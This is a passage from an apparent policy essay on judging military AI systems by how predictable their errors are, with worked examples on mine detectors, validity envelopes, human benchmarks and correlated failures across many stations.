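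The principle requires an organisation to measure how well operators anticipate errors only if it counts the errors they fail to anticipate. The ministry in this example counts those errors, so it has to test its analysts. If it had set its limits for the system's total of 100 errors, it could have done the calculation without finding out whether analysts could anticipate any of them.

Taddeo and colleagues warn that this framework alone would not be enough to identify and reduce the risks, and call for additional policy, guidance and training. The ministry's estimate of six errors includes only the kinds of failure its tests revealed. If a hostile government planted false reports to mislead the system, the true number could be much higher.

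The limits are also open to dispute. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) point out that Cold War risk analyses established accepted thresholds for nuclear systems, but governments have yet to agree on any for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West want the public to have a say in how much harm is acceptable. Otherwise, a ministry could make almost any system acceptable by setting its own limit high enough.

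### When is the more accurate system the better choice?

A strict predictability rule could keep out a system that would save lives. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues that predictability should take priority over performance, but its own mathematics shows why a buyer has to consider both. It defines unpredictability as the lowest average error that any forecaster with a given budget could achieve when predicting how good the system's results will be:

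unpredictability = minimum over available forecasters of the average of (*p* − *v*)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability that the output will be right, and *v* is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The paper allows other scoring rules. The budget can include time, data and computing power, so a system may be predictable for a laboratory but not for an officer with 20 seconds.

If a system is right 90% of the time and nobody can find a pattern in its errors, the best forecast for every case is a 0.9 chance that it will be right. Its unpredictability is then 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9², or 0.09. A system that was always right would score 0, but so would one that was always wrong, because anyone could forecast its failures. If regulators certified systems on predictability alone, they would therefore approve a system that was always wrong.

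The paper's solution is to find a system's "validity envelope", the largest set of cases in which its performance is both good enough and predictable enough. Suppose the navy requires 95% accuracy. System A would fail as a whole, but if the navy knows that all the system's errors occur at night, it can approve the system for daytime use without anyone having to improve it.

This solution doesn't work when a system's errors have no pattern that people can recognise. Suppose a navy is choosing between two mine detectors, each of which labels 1,000 objects on the seabed. Detector C makes 50 errors with no visible pattern. Detector D makes 150, all among 300 objects half buried in sand. Divers can correctly identify any object they inspect.

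| Objects divers can inspect | Errors left with Detector C | Errors left with Detector D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 150 |
| 100 | 45 | 100 |
| 200 | 40 | 50 |
| 300 | 35 | 0 |

The divers inspect objects at random if they use Detector C and half-buried objects if they use Detector D. Detector D is better if they can inspect more than about 222 objects. If ships have to pass through immediately, Detector C leaves 100 fewer errors, and a rule requiring the predictable detector could get sailors killed. A sensible rule would therefore compare teams under their actual working conditions, including the time they have for checks.

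Delay can also lead to deaths. If a new warning system would save ten people a month, 30 people would die during a three-month wait for a certificate, and the test would be worthwhile only if it prevented more harm than that. But a basic test of foresight can be quick. If the watch officer spent 20 seconds on each label, she could write down her predictions for 100 recorded vessels in about 33 minutes. The navy could do this while it completed other preparations, then test rarer situations during limited use. GAO also argues that responsible development helps troops adopt AI "quickly and confidently", so faster adoption may make up for some of the time spent on testing.

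### Are people any easier to predict?

The system's critics may also be holding it to a standard of predictability that humans don't meet. According to the UK government's 2024 concept note, people use mental shortcuts that can fail in new or ambiguous situations, and researchers have identified more than 100 cognitive biases. In a rigid military hierarchy, people may also defer too much to authority. A paper from the British defence institute RUSI goes further, arguing that too many people still do military tasks that technology can do better and faster.

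A fair rule could use how predictable human staff are as the benchmark. A commander would predict the decisions of his current staff, then those of a team using the new system, on cases of similar difficulty. The team would pass if he predicted its decisions, and especially its mistakes, at least as well as the staff's. Kandul and colleagues' moon-landing experiment shows that researchers can compare how well people predict a human and an AI, even when both have the same success rate.

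JSP 936 already allows a different kind of comparison with people. When AI replaces human decision-making, its developers may be able to argue that the risk is no greater than before. For example, a route-planning system should not fail more often than the people who used to plan the routes. This guards against worse performance, but the system could meet the standard and still fail on routes where nobody expected trouble.

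Human predictability is also an incomplete benchmark, because copies of one system can all make the same mistake. Suppose 50 coastal stations each see a smuggler's ship disguised in the same way, and each officer has an independent 10% chance of misidentifying it. On average, five stations will get it wrong, and more than 15 almost never will. If all 50 stations instead rely on one system that has a 10% chance of missing the disguise, there is a 10% chance that they will all get it wrong. The average is five errors in both cases, but a navy that can cope with five may be unable to cope with 50. Regulators would need a separate limit for failures that affect many teams at once.

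The UK concept note also points out that a person can justify a decision and take responsibility for it, while the source of an AI system's decision may be hard to trace. A commander may accept some unpredictability from an officer he can question afterwards. To investigate a surprise from an AI system, he would need records of its inputs, software version and outputs.

To use the benchmark, armed forces would have to find out how well commanders predict their own staff's decisions. They could start with recordings from past exercises, asking a commander to write down what each officer will decide before hearing the decision.
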